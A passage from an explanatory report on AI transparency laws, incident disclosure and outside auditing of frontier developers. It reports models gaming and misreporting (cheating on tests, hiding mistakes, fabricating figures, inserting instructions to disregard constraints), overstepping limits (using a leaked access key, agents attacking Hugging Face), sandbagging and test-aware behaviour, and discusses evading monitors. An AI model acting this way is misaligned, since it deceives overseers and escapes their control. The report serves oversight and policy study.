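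The deadlines in the European code depend mostly on results, and run from when a provider becomes aware of, for example, a serious cyber-security breach or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a model deceived its developer without any such result, a deadline might not apply. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed the European code, but accepted that OpenAI's statement still held.

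The code addresses deception more directly in its provisions on testing, which ask signatories to run evaluations in ways that reduce the risk of a model deceiving the evaluators, for example by sandbagging. This gives signatories a duty to look for deception, which the American deception clauses do not contain.

### System cards and voluntary incident reports

Developers published system cards before any law required them to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models and classifies all of them as highly capable in cyber-security and in biology and chemistry, but none as highly capable of improving AI itself. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a developer can meet SB 53's duty to publish a report on a new model by including the required information in its system card. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the danger from all their models together.

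Details that a developer would rather omit can change what a published figure means. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reports estimates of 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. It considered none of these estimates robust. A reader who saw only the 270-hour estimate would have badly overestimated what the evidence showed.

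Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide which incidents are worth disclosing. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, having reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. The company had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had security consequences for another firm, but had treated the wiki posts more like a research finding.

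On 16 September it published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases from the previous six months. All six involved unreleased models or training runs. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes several of them:

- During training, an unreleased model in the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to its own summaries, some of which told it to disregard its constraints. These summaries let a model continue a long task after its earlier text no longer fits in its context. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
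- While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without admitting it.
- An internal model that was answering questions about company earnings found a leaked access key on a public website and used it. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Unreleased models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting services so that they could cite it as a source.

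None of these cases caused outside damage that would have been hard to keep quiet, so the public would probably not have learned about them without the reports. Readers cannot tell from the reports how many similar cases OpenAI found and left out, or never found. OpenAI itself wrote that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine for themselves.

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' answers to 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although some of the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The individual answers are more useful than the totals for someone worried about hidden behaviour. One question is about the instructions a developer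 gives the people who write new training data, one place where somebody could introduce a secret loyalty. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI disclosed nothing on this question and scored zero.

### Whether disclosure can reveal anything new

The main objection to relying on disclosure is a short argument:

1. A developer can disclose only what it has found.
2. Concealed behaviour is behaviour that ordinary examination does not reveal.
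3. Therefore a duty to disclose does not by itself bring concealed behaviour to light.

A simple formula makes the same point about incident counts. If *N* incidents occur, the developer detects a share *d* of them and reports a share *r* of those it detects, then

number of reports = *N* × *d* × *r*

A reporting law directly affects *r*, the share of detected incidents that a developer reports. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 10 per cent of them, while another has 20 and detects 90 per cent. If both report everything they detect, the first files 10 reports and the second files 18, so the second looks worse even though it had fewer incidents and detected a larger share of them.

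METR took OpenAI's reports of cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol as a good sign, because they showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour and was willing to disclose it. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a finding from another evaluator, Apollo Research, that weakens this reassurance. Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, but this does not show that it recognised fewer tests.

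Defenders of disclosure laws reply that a duty to report gives developers a reason to look for problems. A company that must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk needs a procedure to describe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes a legal risk if it claims to monitor its models but does not. Protected whistleblowers can also report problems that managers would prefer not to know about.

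There is some evidence that exposure leads to better monitoring. Fortune (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate and had failed to alert the staff running the test. OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning and tool use. But the pressure came from an attack on another company, and that attack would have been hard to hide under any law. The case therefore does not show that a reporting duty alone would have had the same effect.

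A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it. A company that rarely finds incidents because it never reviews its transcripts has little to report, and it avoids the bad publicity and awkward questions from the state that a careful reviewer risks. The case for disclosure rules is therefore strongest for rules that require companies to look for problems, such as the European code's provisions on evaluation, and for audits that test whether monitoring works. It is weakest for rules that only require companies to report what they have already found.

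Disclosure can spread what one party knows to people who can use it, even when no one detects anything new. If OpenAI publishes that a model planted instructions in its own summaries, other developers know to search their models' summaries for the same behaviour. The wiki episode shows how important disclosure can be, since OpenAI already knew about the posts but the public learned of them from outsiders.

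### Internal use, secrecy and developers outside the rules

A model can be in use for months before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from these failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

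Developers generally don't have to publish a report on a model until they release it, so this duty would not cover a model used only internally. The incident section of California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires each incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use. It also sets up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Illinois, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer's published framework must also cover these risks. The public may then learn how a company says it handles internal models, but not the results of its risk assessments.

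Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cyber-security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Some secrecy has a purpose beyond commerce, because a detailed public account of a monitoring method may end up in the training data of the models being monitored. Confidential reports to a competent regulator avoid this problem, but nobody else can check whether the regulator understood them.

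California requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents but not to publish a framework. It encourages reports from developers below the compute threshold but does not require them. Advances in training methods could therefore let a developer build a highly capable model that the law does not cover. New York also exempts academic institutions.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, fit these rules poorly. The original developer cannot see what the model does on other people's computers. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy to favour Norwood needs very little computing power and would probably not count as a frontier developer. But outsiders can examine the model's weights themselves, so they depend less on what its developer chooses to disclose. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

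Enforcement rests mainly with public officials. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and private individuals cannot sue under it. Illinois has made the same choice. Neither state's law takes effect until January 2027. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as a foundational but limited regime and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risks.

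California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, so outsiders cannot request them to see how the state has responded. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will go to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymised and combined and trade secrets left out. It may show how many incidents the state reviewed, but not which developers reported them or which reported nothing.

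## Giving outside examiners access

Outsiders can check a company's disclosures only if they have something to examine. The researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions needed no permission, because anyone could obtain and drive the cars. Similarly, anyone can question a released AI model. But its developer controls access to the training records, unreleased models and often the full text of a model's reasoning.

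### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose that an outside examiner wants to know whether the purchasing manager's agent is secretly loyal to Norwood or is hiding something else. The table lists what the examiner could do with each kind of access:

| Access | What the examiner can do | What becomes findable |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the replies | Favouritism that appears when the examiner swaps suppliers' names; a backdoor whose trigger the examiner guesses |
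| Version without safeguards | Make requests that the released model would refuse | Abilities and tendencies that refusals cover up |
| Full reasoning text | Read the chain of thought and, with some arrangements, edit it | Plans the model writes down; stated recognition of a test |
| Activations | Use probes, descriptions and steering | Unspoken recognition of a test, and its effect on behaviour |
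| Weights | Fine-tune the model | Sandbagging; a suspected behaviour that the model picks up too easily |
| Training records | Search the data, the rewards and earlier versions | Poisoned documents; a reward that favoured Norwood by accident |
| Staff | Interview employees and read internal messages | Faults the company noticed but never published; an order to plant the loyalty |

An examiner can use the weights without receiving a copy. The company can run the fine-tuning the examiner asks for and return only the results.

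### The argument against black-box audits

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their case comes down to this:

1. A rigorous audit has to support conclusions about inputs that the auditors did not try.
2. Outputs alone support such conclusions poorly, because they don't show why the model behaved as it did.
3. With white-box access, auditors can do everything they could do before, and can also search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internals and fine-tune it.
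4. Records of how the developer built and tested the model tell auditors where to look.
5. Developers can grant this access without unacceptable risk to their security or trade secrets.
6. Therefore a rigorous audit should include white-box access and these records.

The rule of three supports the first two steps, since a million clean tests provide little evidence about a rare trigger that none of them contained. White-box access makes the search more efficient because auditors can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. They can then follow the gradients towards a failure instead of guessing.

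Evidence that white-box access helps in practice is mixed. Fine-tuning and training data helped auditors in several experiments, but the best tool in AuditBench used only text. The case for giving examiners access to fine-tuning and training records is therefore stronger than the case for giving them access to activations. Outsiders sometimes need no special access, as when the Nightingale Collective found the wiki posts by OpenAI's agents.

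Developers are most likely to dispute the fifth step. Giving examiners access to a model gives thieves more people and computers to target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses. Developers also worry that an examiner's report could reveal their training methods to competitors.

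Casper and colleagues proposed three safeguards. An interface can run the examiners' methods on weights that never leave the developer's computers. Examiners can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Contracts can bind them to confidentiality, as in financial auditing. The 2026 arrangements rely heavily on examiners working at the company's offices. This reduces the risk of theft, but the examiners then have to trust that the company's machines are running the right model, unless a chip attests to which weights are running. Secrecy also remains in dispute, because examiners who have seen confidential evidence will want to publish it.

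### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases a similar argument on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an examiner has to find out how often that happens and how much it changes the model's behaviour. The model's written remarks are a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested 0.8 per cent of the time, while its activations indicated recognition that it did not mention 6.5 per cent of the time.

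To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, an examiner has to change that belief. Apollo did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when Apollo removed reasoning about being tested. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when Apollo inserted such reasoning. An ordinary user cannot edit a model's reasoning, so this experiment required more than black-box access.

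Apollo wants outside evaluators to have at least the following:

- the full chain of thought
- permission to fine-tune the model
- versions with fewer safeguards
- activations
- a steered version that is less able to recognise tests, if the developer uses one itself

Its general rule is that outside examiners should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the examiners don't need it. The rule is useful because no one has to settle which tools work best, and the access it requires will change as the tools do. It gives less protection if the developer's own tests are shallow.

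Apollo also argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness distorts every black-box result. This is a reasonable precaution, although the distortion can be in either direction. Apollo expects isolated test environments to provide enough security but leaves the details to the research community. Apollo is an evaluator, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

### METR's investigations of incidents

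OpenAI invited METR to examine the attack on Hugging Face at the end of July 2026. METR had planned a single two-day visit but spent six days at OpenAI's offices, because OpenAI asked the team back twice, first to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts. The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

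METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says it mentioned every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

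In September Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate the four cases in which its own models had entered real systems. On paper this gives METR more freedom, since its investigators may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees may tell them confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December. Its October and November reports on Anthropic deal with other questions.

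The incident in AISI's tests has been examined a second time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report on AISI's website. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it designed and ran the test that went wrong.

### Examiners inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

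Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. The stated aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators', since much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. The six METR employees taking part have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

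OpenAI took longer. In September it published principles for outside assessors, one of which, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for attempts by models to subvert controls, and ask whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.
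- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

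In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The table compares the main terms:

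| Arrangement | Who chose the examiner | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI, for anything not public | METR |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic | METR's policy is to take no fee | Anthropic | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's policy is to take no fee; Anthropic supplies equipment | Anthropic, within limits | METR, with no veto |
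| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, with limits on some subjects |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. This limit matters a great deal for concealed behaviour because the public has the least information about internal models, and will learn nothing more about them from this arrangement. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

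Conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. An engineer who suspected an executive of planting a secret loyalty might well stay silent under that rule.

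Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an examiner has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

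### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggest what outside examination can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

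An assurance based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, whereas one based on good evidence about a model's aims might last longer. Anthropic's conclusion could therefore be correct for July but of little help in judging its next models.

The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. The later agreement without a veto is still an improvement, because a vetoed review might have left no public trace.

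Two more reports, based on much more access, followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

For the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a lot of confidential material. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

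Readers therefore know that most of the key evidence is missing, but they cannot check how METR reasoned from it. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another examiner might have read it differently. Giving a second organisation the same access would be one way to test this.

### The powers of an accident investigator

After an aircraft crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can inspect the wreckage, demand records and subpoena witnesses without the airline's consent, but METR has no such powers over AI companies.

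Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts employees of AI labs. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

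METR has now criticised Anthropic several times in its later reports, which counts against the idea that it cannot do so. It can publish a warning but still has no authority to make the company act on it. The concern about staffing has grown, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and is also investigating incidents. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

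METR wants more access than companies have been giving it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on internal models and other private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

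The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) lists the access outside researchers would need. They would run the models involved, see complete transcripts or reconstruct the conditions, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would try to find out which part of training produced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would address it. METR's investigation at OpenAI could not answer either question because its scope excluded earlier incidents in training and the planned remedies. METR accepts that a full investigation might take months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

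In its report on Hugging Face, METR answers some of the criticism of voluntary terms. It depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next incident. METR admits that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It credits OpenAI with providing unredacted transcripts and unusually generous use of its models while the company's own inquiry continued.

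An investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back, but would still need the company's help, much as air accident investigators rely on manufacturers' engineers to explain an aircraft. In METR's case, OpenAI's staff had to find the relevant transcripts, and the first set they provided was incomplete.
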